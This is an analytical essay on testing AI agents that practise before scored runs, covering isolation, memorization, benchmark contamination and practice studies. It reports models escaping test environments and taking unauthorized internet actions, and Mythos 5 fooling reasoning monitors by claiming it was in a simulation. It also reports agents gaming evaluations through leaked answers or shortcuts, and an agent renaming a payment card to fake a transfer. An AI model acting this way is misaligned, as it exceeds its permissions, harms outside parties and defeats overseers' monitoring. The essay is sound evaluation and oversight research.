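Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation can fail in other ways. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident, reported by UK AISI in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the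 testers had deliberately given it access.

These incidents happened during evaluation runs, but a practice period needs at least as much protection. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and practice may last for days. An agent that is exploring will try every connection it can find, and evaluators may watch less closely when they aren't scoring the agent. Evaluators should therefore check every route to the internet before practice starts.

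Evaluators should also tell the agent which systems it may access. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 was harder to discourage, so instructions can't replace a closed network. The agent needs a way to stop and report that a task is broken, which might have helped the version of Opus 4.6 that couldn't abandon its task.

In TIBER-EU tests the control team can halt the attack at any time, and AI evaluators need the same power. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a set of monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. The agent's actions, such as contacting an address outside the test, should therefore trigger an automatic stop, whatever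 reason it gives for them.

Resetting the environment is not enough to clean up after practice. An agent that reached systems outside the test environment may have saved a real company's passwords or addresses in its notes, and it could use them in the scored attempt. TIBER-EU testers have to remove the tools they installed and dispose of the data they collected. Evaluators should likewise inspect an agent's notes and scripts before loading them into the next run, and discard anything that came from outside the test environment.

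Strict isolation makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. Evaluators can recover some realism by putting copies of useful websites and software inside the closed network. The copies will be incomplete, so a failed attack there is somewhat weaker evidence of safety, but a mistake during practice won't damage a company that never agreed to take part.

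## Telling familiarity from memorization

An agent often scores higher after a practice period, and the evaluator has to decide why. People who want to score only the first encounter suspect memorization, while supporters of practice periods expect that the agent has become familiar with the environment. The agent's notes don't always show which explanation is right. For example, the note "supplier approvals are in the Legal folder" helps with every later audit at the pharmaceutical company until someone moves the folder.

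The most practical way to tell familiarity from memorization is by whether what the agent learned transfers, since only familiarity still helps when the tasks or the layout change. An evaluator can check this by changing either one and testing again, without knowing what happens inside the model. Defined this way, the difference is a matter of degree. If the agent learns that the company files approvals by supplier number, that will help with next year's audits but perhaps not after a change of record system. If it learns how to search a badly organized drive, that will help in both cases.

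### Orientation and drilling in tests for people

Educational testers have long had to decide which kinds of preparation are fair. They call the ability they want to measure the *construct*. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two ways a score can misrepresent it. *Construct-irrelevant difficulty* makes a score too low, as when a history test uses such hard prose that poor readers can't show what they know. *Construct-irrelevant easiness* makes a score too high. Messick's example is a sight-reading exam in which some musicians have already practised the piece they are supposed to be seeing for the first time.

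An agent that doesn't know the company's record system discards unsaved changes may fail an audit for reasons that have little to do with auditing. An hour of orientation would remove that difficulty and make the score a better measure of auditing, but an hour of practice on the actual test audits would make it a worse one. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) makes the same distinction for school exams. It warns that practising on the real questions undermines a test, but accepts that getting used to the format can make scores more accurate.

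Which difficulties are irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. Working out an unfamiliar interface is a distraction in a test of auditing, but it is much of what ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure. Even remembering answers can be legitimate. *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* points out that memory for particular items is part of the ability being tested when the task is learning word pairs, but not when it is manipulating objects.

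Research on people who take the same kind of test twice gives some idea of how much practice transfers. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) summarizes several meta-analyses of cognitive tests. Scores rise by an average of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people repeat an identical test, and by 0.22 to 0.23 when the second test has different questions, so a little more than half of the improvement seems to carry over to new questions. A gain of 0.40 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, and a gain of 0.22 to about the 59th. One of these meta-analyses, *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018), drew on 174 samples from 122 studies.

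Memory could explain the larger gain on identical tests. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* notes that someone who recognizes a question may recall the answer, though recognition can also calm their nerves or remind them of a useful strategy. But Sommer and Arendasy report that people often gain almost as much when the second test changes only the surface of the questions. The old answers would no longer be right, so much of what people carry over must be a method for solving one type of question. The gains don't seem to extend to broader abilities such as general reasoning.

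If an evaluator creates a test variant by replacing only the suppliers' names, a script that the agent wrote for last year's audits will run just as well on the new ones. The result will look like transfer, although the agent may have learned nothing that would help if the work itself changed.

Sommer and Arendasy also report that familiarizing people with a test's mechanics has a negligible effect on their scores, while practice questions add 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations and coaching adds 0.33 to 0.64. Agents may well gain more from familiarization than people do. Most people who sit a test have sat many others, but the format itself may be an obstacle for an agent, as the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-3 apparently were for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

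### What to hold out

To rule out memorization, an evaluator has to hold out some test material, and how much depends on the claim the score will support. *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) proposes that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what its developers could see. It sorts benchmarks into four levels of generality and counts how many of 33 agent benchmarks held out the right material for their level. The examples in the table come from the pharmaceutical company.

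| Claim about the agent | What to hold out | Example | Benchmarks that do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do this task under these conditions | Fresh examples of the same kind | New audits in the same record system | 1 of 2 |
| It can do this task even if conditions change | Examples from changed conditions | Audits after a redesign of the record system | 4 of 10 |
| It can do any task in this field | Whole tasks | Payroll, if developers saw only audits | 3 of 18 |
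| It can work in any field | Whole fields | Laboratory work, if developers saw only office work | 0 of 3 |

Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set or designers who intended to add one. Another 17 had no held-out set and no announced plans for one. The reviewers often had to guess the intended level because the designers hadn't made it clear. Some newer benchmarks are much stricter, including ARC-AGI-3, which keeps most of its games private.

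Agent benchmarks are especially easy to overfit because they often contain only a few hundred tasks. In principle, a developer could score 100% on many of them without retraining the model, by storing the answers in the harness. Subtler forms of overfitting are hard to spot, and they can arise without any intention to cheat if developers keep whichever changes raise the score, a familiar problem on public leaderboards.

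The clearest example in *AI Agents That Matter* is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and GitLab. The top agent on its leaderboard, STeP, scored 35.8%, over ten percentage points more than the next best. STeP's developers had written policies for the kinds of task in the benchmark. Several tasks involve opening a Reddit user's profile, for instance, which STeP did by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address.

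The shortcut works on the real Reddit too, until Reddit changes its addresses. STeP's developers meant to build reusable policies for tasks they knew in advance, so the design suited their purpose. But a company choosing an agent from the leaderboard could easily have assumed that STeP would do as well on other websites, where those policies would be useless. Even small failure rates compound, because an agent may call such policies dozens of times in one task. If each call works 99% of the time and a task needs 30 of them, the agent will complete only about 74% of tasks.

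Claude Opus 4.6 has since beaten that score with general-purpose instructions, reaching 68.0% on WebArena according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Two systems that combine several agents scored higher, at 71.6% and 74.3%. Anthropic notes that many top systems also use instructions written for the particular websites, so it is unclear how much of their lead they would keep on a website outside the benchmark.

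### A four-cell test

To measure transfer directly, an evaluator can test agents with and without practice, in the original environment and in a changed one. Suppose the evaluator makes two copies of the pharmaceutical company's files. The first is the environment in which some of the agents practised. In the second, the folders have new names and locations, the suppliers are different, and the company has a new rule about who may approve them. Every agent then attempts audits that none of them has seen. These results are invented:

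| | Same environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Without practice | 40% | 40% |
| With practice in the original | 70% | 62% |
| Gain from practice | 30 points | 22 points |

Practice added 30 points in the environment where the agents practised and 22 in the changed one, so 73% of the gain transferred. The other 8 points came from knowledge useful only in the original environment, such as the location of a particular file. They can't have come from remembered answers, because all the audits were new. To measure recall as well, an evaluator could add the practised audits as a third column. If the practised agents scored 90% on those, 20 further points would be specific to audits they had already done.

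The 8 points aren't necessarily a flaw in the score, because the company that owns the files will benefit from all 30 points as long as it doesn't change its folders. A second company with similar software should expect a gain closer to 22 points, and a company with entirely different software might gain much less.

### How the four-cell test can mislead

Leaving out the cell for unpractised agents in the changed environment can ruin the result, because the change may itself make the tasks easier or harder. Suppose the reorganized drive is easier to use, so that unpractised agents would score 50% there. The practised agents' 62% is then a gain of only 12 points, but an evaluator who skipped that cell and assumed 40% would report 22. If the reorganized drive were harder to use, the evaluator would underestimate the gain and blame memorization for the extra difficulty.

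It is difficult to make two versions of a test equally hard. Test designers distinguish features of a question that affect its difficulty from surface features that don't. Changing only the surface features is the safest way to keep difficulty constant, but practice then raises people's scores almost as much as it does on an identical test. Deeper changes are better at exposing memorized procedures, but they are more likely to alter the difficulty. For human tests, Sommer and Arendasy describe building questions that differ in their deeper features but turn out equally hard. For agents, the evaluator could create several reorganized drives, try them on unpractised agents, and keep those on which the agents score about the same as on the original.

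Scores near the top of the scale make transfer hard to measure, even when the evaluator has all four cells. If unpractised agents already score 80% in the changed environment, practice can add at most 20 points there, so a 30-point gain in the original environment could not fully transfer. Tasks that leave room for improvement in both versions are better.

Detecting memorization takes more tasks than one might expect. With 100 separate audits in each cell, the 22-point gain in the changed environment has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is clearly above zero. But the 8-point difference between the two gains depends on all four scores and has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agents had memorized anything. Detecting an 8-point difference would take roughly 560 audits per cell, though giving practised and unpractised agents the same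 audits would reduce that number. The evaluator should also repeat the practice period, because Arora and Liu prepared agents three times from the same cases and got very different scores.

Practised agents may even do worse than newcomers in the changed environment. An agent whose notes send it to a folder that no longer exists can use up its whole budget looking there, or find an old copy of the approval rule and apply it. An employer would want to know this, because the agent could make the same mistakes after a reorganization. If practised agents do worse, the evaluator should read the records of the failed attempts to see whether they checked their notes against what they saw, since an agent that does this is much safer than one that simply trusts its notes.

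### Practising on millions of similar puzzles

The four-cell test needs agents that haven't practised, but if the practice happened during a model's training, an unpractised copy of the model may not exist. ARC Prize ran into this problem with its first two benchmarks, which are made up of puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize made the puzzles reasonably distinct from one another and kept the official test set private so that nobody could memorize the answers.

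According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models have got around this protection. A developer can have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles are much like the public ones, most of them will then be similar to puzzles the model has already practised, leaving it little to work out during the test.

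The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either by accident or on purpose. Its main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as plain numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. But in its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

This is convincing evidence that Gemini's training included a good deal of ARC material. It is weaker evidence that the training inflated its score, and it is little help in estimating by how much, since knowing the colours doesn't reveal the rule behind a new puzzle. Other developers practised openly. The team that won the foundation's 2025 competition reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model and artificially generated puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that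 the company had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic then corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test puzzles. Its reported scores came from a separate set that it had not used in training.

By the transfer definition, a model that solves unseen puzzles after such training has become familiar with this type of puzzle, which is more than memorization. That would be enough if the goal were only to solve ARC puzzles, but the foundation wanted to measure the ability to learn something new. To support that broader claim, it would have to hold out whole types of problem. Practice can make a person better at one kind of reasoning test without making them better at reasoning, and the same may be true of a model.

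This is why the private games in ARC-AGI-3 are so unlike the public ones. The private games are also harder, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that a model memorized the public games. A model that had never seen any of the games could also score lower on the private ones.

### Harnesses fitted to particular games

People can also put the practice into the harness. To demonstrate the extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people recorded. A four-cell test would expose this because the recorded moves wouldn't work in a game with a different layout.

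Most harnesses are harder to judge. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game it was 0.0% with or without the harness.

In the foundation's own example, the harness transferred almost perfectly to one game and not at all to another, though neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with. This result is more mixed than the foundation's conclusion that success with such harnesses on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. An average of 49% would describe neither game's result. Evaluators who test transfer should therefore report each changed environment separately and use more than one or two.

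Some harness improvements transfer widely. The adapter that helped GPT-6 Astra so much on the private games, for example, contained no strategy for any particular game. The foundation keeps harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 on a separate community leaderboard because it wants its official scores to reflect the model's ability, not the ingenuity of the people who prepared it. It also expects the most general ideas from harness research to end up in the models.

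### Finding the answer by search

An agent with internet access can find an answer during the test that it never saw in training or practice. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three search agents from the company Perplexity on popular question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3% of the questions on that exam, the agents came across copies of the test, with answers, on the website Hugging Face. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the copy, and submitted that instead.

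Comparing accuracy on the leaked questions with accuracy on the rest could misstate the leak's effect, because the leaked questions might be easier or harder. Han and colleagues therefore reran the leaked questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. That would hardly change anyone's view of a model, but it could change the order at the top of a leaderboard.

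Blocking one website doesn't solve the problem. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on two of the three question sets fell further, which suggests that other pages also contained answers. Test designers often add a *canary string*, distinctive text that lets developers find the test and remove it from training data, but Han and colleagues found that people had cut it out of some copies.

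Most of what search contributed was probably legitimate. One agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam roughly tripled when it could search, far more than the leaked copies can explain. Banning search would remove a useful skill along with the contamination. It is better to block known leaks, check the records for others, and rerun the affected questions.

Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. An improved check flagged 11 questions that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in ways the test's designers didn't intend. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and their score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong instead, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%, which would have understated what the agents could do.

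An unintended solution therefore doesn't show whether an agent could have found a proper one. Anthropic ran the same check on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also flagged 11 questions, but the agents got only 5 right on the second attempt. Rerunning the questions without the leak is a small transfer test and worth the modest effort.

### Skill or a flaw in the test?

An agent can also find a shortcut without leaked answers, by discovering a real feature of the environment that makes the task much easier than the evaluator expected. The card that Epoch AI banned from its board game is an example. A longer practice period makes such discoveries more likely. Evaluators then have to decide whether the agent has shown skill or exposed a fault in the test.

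*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a report by Hamin and Edelman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wanted to measure and how the test works in practice. NIST's *Background*, part of the same report, explains that it makes no difference whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better, so a model can act in good faith and still produce a meaningless score.

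For leaked solutions, CAISI compares the test with the situation it is supposed to represent. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes a benchmark in which agents fix old bugs in real software. Some agents downloaded a later version of the program and read the developers' fix. A programmer working on a new bug could not do that, so evaluators shouldn't count those solutions. By the same reasoning, an agent that reads the program's manual online is not cheating, because a programmer would read it too.

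This standard works less well when the shortcut would also exist in real life. In one of CAISI's hacking tests, agents had to disable or alter a server by exploiting a particular flaw in its software. Some flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, which satisfied the automatic marking without using the flaw. CAISI counted these successes as cheating, and they made up at least 4.8% of the attempts on that benchmark, compared with 0.3% or less for each kind of cheating it found on two others. These successes don't show whether a model can exploit known flaws. But a company that wants to know whether an agent could take its server offline should count them, because a real attacker could flood the server too.

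The strongest argument against relying on intention is that evaluators can see the results and then change what they say they intended. They may call a surprising method cheating when a rival's model uses it and ingenuity when their own does. Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating before the test what they want to measure and which methods don't count, and by telling the agents the same thing. Otherwise the comparison favours models that ignore the spirit of the instructions, as CAISI points out, since a model that uses a loophole will score higher than one that follows the intended route.

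Even a clear rule will miss some shortcuts, because nobody can list them all in advance. ddkang reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that researchers checked ten popular agent benchmarks and found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven. When an agent finds a method that the rules don't cover, the evaluator can ask whether it would work outside the test and whether the people relying on the agent would accept it. STeP's way of opening a Reddit profile meets both conditions for someone who needs an agent for Reddit. But suppose an auditing agent discovers that the company's record system approves any supplier whose file is empty. Using this would work outside the test, but no employer would want the agent to finish its audits that way. The company would want to hear about the fault, and an evaluator could reasonably give credit for reporting it.

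## How much practice changes scores

Researchers measure the effect of practice by having the same agent attempt the same held-out tasks with and without practising first. In recent studies, the effect has ranged from a loss of 22 points out of 100 to a gain of 27. Those extremes came from different methods on different tests, but even within one study, the same amount of exploration has helped some agents and hurt others.

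### Studying under a budget

Samuel and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, and they defined the problem formally. A *studying system*, S, receives an environment, E, and a *frozen solver*, which is an agent whose weights and harness stay the same throughout. Without seeing the test, the system explores the environment and leaves files there for the solver, at a cost of no more than a study budget, B. The solver then attempts the held-out tasks. If R(E) is the solver's average score in the original environment and R(S(E)) is its average score after study, the aim is to find the system that maximizes

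average of R(S(E)) over many environments, with cost of study ≤ B

The difference R(S(E)) − R(E) is a learning score, like the one Epoch AI calculates for its board game. The solver is frozen, so study can raise its score only through the files the system leaves behind.

Samuel and colleagues compared four studying systems. PREPING invents practice tasks, attempts them and writes down the lessons. Corpus2Skill follows a fixed procedure that summarizes documents and sorts them into topics. The other two are open-ended agents that decide for themselves how to explore and what to write. One of them also has an archive of ready-made methods, including PREPING and Corpus2Skill. Each system studied each environment three times, and the solver attempted every task three times with each set of files. The scores are out of 100:

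| Benchmark | What the agent works with | No study | PREPING | Corpus2Skill | Open-ended | Open-ended with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCP-Grep | About 100,000 documents | 19.7 | 28.5 | 47.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| OfficeQA | 697 Treasury bulletins | 54.9 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 61.5 |
| Harvey LAB | 9,288 files of a fictional law firm | 26.0 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| DABStep | Payment data and manuals, in seven files | 35.3 | 46.4 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 52.9 |
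| APEX-Agents | 31 simulated office projects | 18.3 | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| AppWorld | Simulated everyday apps, such as email | 57.6 | 64.5 | 60.3 | 68.8 | 66.5 |

Practice improved the score in 21 of the 24 comparisons, with a median gain of about 6 points. All three losses and the largest gain came from Corpus2Skill, which sorts documents by topic. This sorting helps a lot with 100,000 documents but is no use with seven.

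The 24 comparisons are not fully independent, because the four on each benchmark share the same unstudied score. Results also varied between study sessions. On DABStep, the open-ended agent with the archive gained an average of 17.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points across its three sessions. The agent also sometimes made poor choices. On BCP-Grep, it never used Corpus2Skill, which was in its archive and would have raised its score far more than the methods it chose.

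### Why bigger budgets rarely helped

To test whether more practice raises scores further, Samuel and colleagues gave PREPING and the two open-ended agents practice budgets of $1, $5, $10, $25 and $50 on three benchmarks. On OfficeQA and APEX-Agents, no method improved steadily as the budget grew. Larger budgets clearly helped only on the law firm's files, and only for the open-ended agents. The score of the agent without the archive rose from 27.1 to 34.8 points, and the score of the one with it rose from 24.9 to 33.2.

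One explanation for the flat results is that the studying agents don't know how to spend a larger budget. Their instructions state the amount, but the agents may not track their spending or adjust their plans to the budget. An agent with $50 may do much the same things as an agent with $5, only for longer. An agent that planned better might gain more from the extra money than current agents do.

Reading more files didn't reliably help either. Corpus2Skill processed all 697 Treasury bulletins but did worse than methods that looked at only some of them. In the law firm, finding the right tool seems to have mattered more than the amount of reading. The firm's Word documents, spreadsheets and emails need a special reading tool, which both open-ended agents found. Their solvers scored between 35 and 38 points, while the solvers of methods that never used the tool scored between 22 and 31.

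### How many tasks must share the cost

Study costs money once and can then help with every later task, so whether it is worth paying for depends on how many tasks there are. An agent that hasn't studied can instead raise its score by attempting each task several times and keeping the best result. Samuel and colleagues found that such an agent needed two to eight attempts per task to beat a single attempt by the best agent that had studied.

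Suppose the unstudied agent needs k attempts at a cost of c₀ each, while the studied agent needs one attempt at a cost of c₁. Study then saves k × c₀ − c₁ on every task, and the number of tasks needed to recover its cost is

N = cost of study ÷ (k × c₀ − c₁)

The table applies this formula to the average costs that Samuel and colleagues report for the highest-scoring method on each benchmark. For APEX-Agents, the figures are per project because each project needs its own study.

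| Benchmark and method | Attempts without study | Cost of study | Saving per task | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA, open-ended | 2 | $0.76 | $0.30 | 3 |
| AppWorld, open-ended | 4 | $2.18 | $0.58 | 4 |
| BCP-Grep, Corpus2Skill | 8 | $127.65 | $3.54 | 37 |
| DABStep, open-ended with archive | 5 | $19.47 | $0.49 | 40 |
| Harvey LAB, open-ended with archive | 3 | $31.21 | $0.45 | 70 |
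| APEX-Agents, open-ended with archive | 2 | $18.85 | $0.22 | 88 |

A project in APEX-Agents has only about 15 tasks, too few for the highest-scoring method to recover its cost. The open-ended agent without the archive scored just 0.9 points lower, and its studying cost $2.16 per project, which it would recover after ten tasks. A company with little work for an agent can therefore lose money by choosing the highest-scoring method.

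These calculations favour the agent that hasn't studied, because they assume that somebody can recognize the best of its attempts. That is easy if a computer program either runs or crashes, but hard if each attempt gives a different figure for last year's profit. When nobody can pick out the right answer, repeated attempts don't help much, and the company has to ask what another correct answer is worth. On DABStep, studying added 17.6 correct answers per 100 questions and raised the cost of each attempt by less than a cent. Studying pays for itself after 116 questions if a correct answer is worth $1 to the company, and after 12 if it is worth $10.

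Files also go out of date. If the pharmaceutical company reorganizes its shared drive every month and the agent has to study it again, the company must recover the cost of each round of study over that month's audits.

### Some models explore badly

In Samuel and colleagues' experiments, a strong model did most of the studying. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weaker models can explore usefully too. It used three text-based environments, in which an agent finds and moves household objects, runs simple science experiments, or gathers materials to craft items.

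They measured exploration by *checkpoint coverage*. For each environment they listed facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as which rooms it can reach, where the important objects are and what it can do with them. Coverage is the share of these checkpoints that the agent finds:

coverage = checkpoints found ÷ all checkpoints

Each model could explore for up to 100 steps with no task in mind. A summary of what it had learned then went to a small model, Qwen3-4B, which attempted the tasks. Because the same small model always did the tasks, any change in its success rate depended on who had explored. The figures are averages over the three environments:

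| Explorer | Coverage | Change in task success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

The three small models stopped early or repeated the same steps, and the solver did slightly worse with their summaries than with none. The losses are small and all measured against the same three unassisted scores, so they could be partly due to chance. But the solver beat those same scores with summaries from GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the quality of the exploration made the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 helped most on the science experiments, where success rose by 11.7 points.

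Training models to complete tasks made them worse at exploring. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 22.2% to 12.6%. Ye and colleagues think the reward for finishing tasks teaches models to go straight for familiar solutions. When they alternated this training with rounds that rewarded coverage, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77.2% of tasks without exploring first and 79.5% after exploring. With task training alone, it had scored 73.9% and 73.5% respectively. Most of the improvement appeared even when the model did not explore first, perhaps because it had learned to try something else when an action failed. In failed attempts, models with only task training usually kept repeating the same action.

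Too little exploration can be worse than none. In one test, Ye and colleagues limited the explorer to ten steps, and the solver's success rate fell with both of the models used as explorers. An evaluator who allows a very short practice period may therefore lower scores and wrongly conclude that practice is useless.

### Practice needs goals and a filter

An agent that explores without a goal may learn the wrong things, even if it explores well. *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method of the same name, compared free exploration with practice on invented tasks. On AppWorld, an agent with no preparation scored 53.1 points. Reading the documentation or exploring at random raised this to 54.7, and exploring with a list of the functions already tried raised it to 55.6. The agent scored 70.2 after practising on 100 tasks it had made up.

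Choi and colleagues suggest that free exploration teaches an agent what individual functions do but not how to combine them. An agent may discover how to log in to the email app and how to list contacts without working out how to email everyone who came to a party. This would also explain why free exploration helped much more on BFCL v3, a test of calling functions correctly, where it raised the score from 33.8 to between 43.9 and 46.1. Invented tasks still produced the highest score there, at 53.1.

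Some invented tasks are impossible, so PREPING has the model check each practice attempt in a separate step and save lessons only from feasible tasks. On AppWorld's standard test, success was 69.6% with no practice. Practice without this check or the records that guide the choice of new tasks lowered it to 47.8%. Adding only the check raised it to 78.2%, and the complete method reached 83.7%.

One of the unfiltered lessons shows how practice can make an agent much worse. The agent had set itself the task of sending $100 to a Wells Fargo payment card, but the card had expired. It deleted the card, renamed a MasterCard "Wells Fargo" and sent the money there. It then saved this trick in its notes as a general rule for whenever a named card or account is invalid.

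More practice helped in this experiment, but with quickly diminishing returns. Success on the standard test rose from 69.6% to 76.6% with thirty invented tasks, 80.0% with fifty, 83.7% with a hundred and 84.3% with three hundred. Samuel and colleagues found that scores stayed flat as the budget grew, but they didn't vary the budget on AppWorld, so their results don't contradict this.

Invented tasks were almost as useful as real ones. An agent that learned from AppWorld's own training tasks scored 67.8 on average, below PREPING's 70.2, and one that kept learning from the test tasks as it did them scored 71.3. Starting PREPING with ten solved examples raised its success on the standard test by only 1.4 points. Evaluators who worry that sample tasks would reveal too much about the test can therefore leave them out without losing much of the benefit of practice, at least in an environment as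 well documented as AppWorld.

The size of the gain also depends on the model. On the standard test, PREPING added 14.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model in the main experiments, but only 5.3 for GPT-5.1. When Samuel and colleagues tried the method on AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5 and half as many practice tasks, it added about 7 points.

### Finding something is not the same as using it

Practice can also fail because the agent doesn't use what it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by placing solutions where agents could find them. On two benchmarks they put a file named "solution" in the agent's working folder, and on AppWorld they added a command whose description said it would return the complete solution to the task. They counted how often agents came across the file or command and how often they opened or ran it.

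| Benchmark | Attempts in which agents saw the solution | Attempts in which they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6% |

On the AppWorld benchmark, the description appeared in 97.5% of attempts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but the model ran the command in 0.5%. Its success rate rose by only 2.6 percentage points, although the answer was available in every attempt.

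The results give some reason to doubt that agents ignore a file named "solution" only because they regard using it as cheating. When gpt-oss-120b had more time to reason, it used the solution more often, in 11% of attempts on Terminal-Bench at the lowest setting and 37% at the highest. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to use a solution they had seen, though the tool shouldn't affect their honesty. Engländer and colleagues think that agents with such a tool fall back on habits from training and stop examining what is around them. They also found that the instructions that made agents investigate most on Terminal-Bench gave the best results on the ordinary version of the test, which had no hidden solutions.

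The experiment covered three models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, so newer agents may be more attentive. The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that the problem is more basic, because today's agents explore by trying random variations without building a picture of the environment and correcting it as they go. If so, longer practice will produce more observations but not necessarily more understanding.

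### Context files for coding agents

Software developers already do something similar in their everyday work. Many of them keep a file called AGENTS.md among a project's code, with an overview of the project and instructions for any AI agent that works on it. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, and several coding agents can explore a project and write one automatically. The files that agents write are study artifacts, since the agent makes them before it knows what the task will be.

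*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without these files on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. With files written by AI models, success fell by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, neither a significant change, while costs rose by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised success by 2.4%, which could also be chance, but they did significantly better than the AI-written files.

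The agents did read and follow the files. When a file recommended a tool, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains the extra cost. But having an overview in the file didn't noticeably reduce the number of steps agents needed to reach the code that needed changing. One model needed more steps because it kept looking for the file and rereading it, although it already had the contents.

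A likely reason is that the agents could learn most of this by themselves. Code is usually easy to search, and all the projects were in Python, which models know very well. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that the files might help more with rarer languages. The files might also save time in other conditions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which such files made OpenAI's coding agents more efficient, but that study didn't control for how the agents received the information.

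### An older record from navigation

The longest record of scores with and without practice comes from *vision-and-language navigation*, in which an agent follows written directions through a building. Researchers in this field were publishing separate results for practised and unpractised agents years before anyone tested office agents this way. Most of these results predate today's language-model agents, so they are little help in estimating how much current models would gain.

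The main benchmark, Room-to-Room, appeared in 2018 and uses photographs of real homes. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agent jumps between fixed viewpoints as it follows instructions such as "Go upstairs and pass the table in the living room." It succeeds if it stops within three metres of the target. The final test has 4,173 instructions in 18 buildings that are not in the training data.

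Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, describe three kinds of entry on the public leaderboard:

- In a *single run*, the agent walks through the building once. It may not explore or map the building beforehand, and it may not make several attempts. This was the main category.
- With *pre-exploration*, the agent first explores the test buildings and updates its weights, then makes a single run. Tan and colleagues compare it to a robot vacuum cleaner, which spends most of its life in one home.
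- In *beam search*, the agent collects many possible routes for each instruction and chooses the one that seems to fit best.

Some researchers entered the same method in more than one category, which gives paired results:

| Method | Single run | Pre-exploration | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower (2018) | 35.0% | – | 53.5% |
| Self-Monitoring (2019) | 48.0% | – | 61.0% |
| Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching (2018) | 43.1% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
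| Tan and colleagues (2019) | 51.5% | 63.9% | 68.9% |

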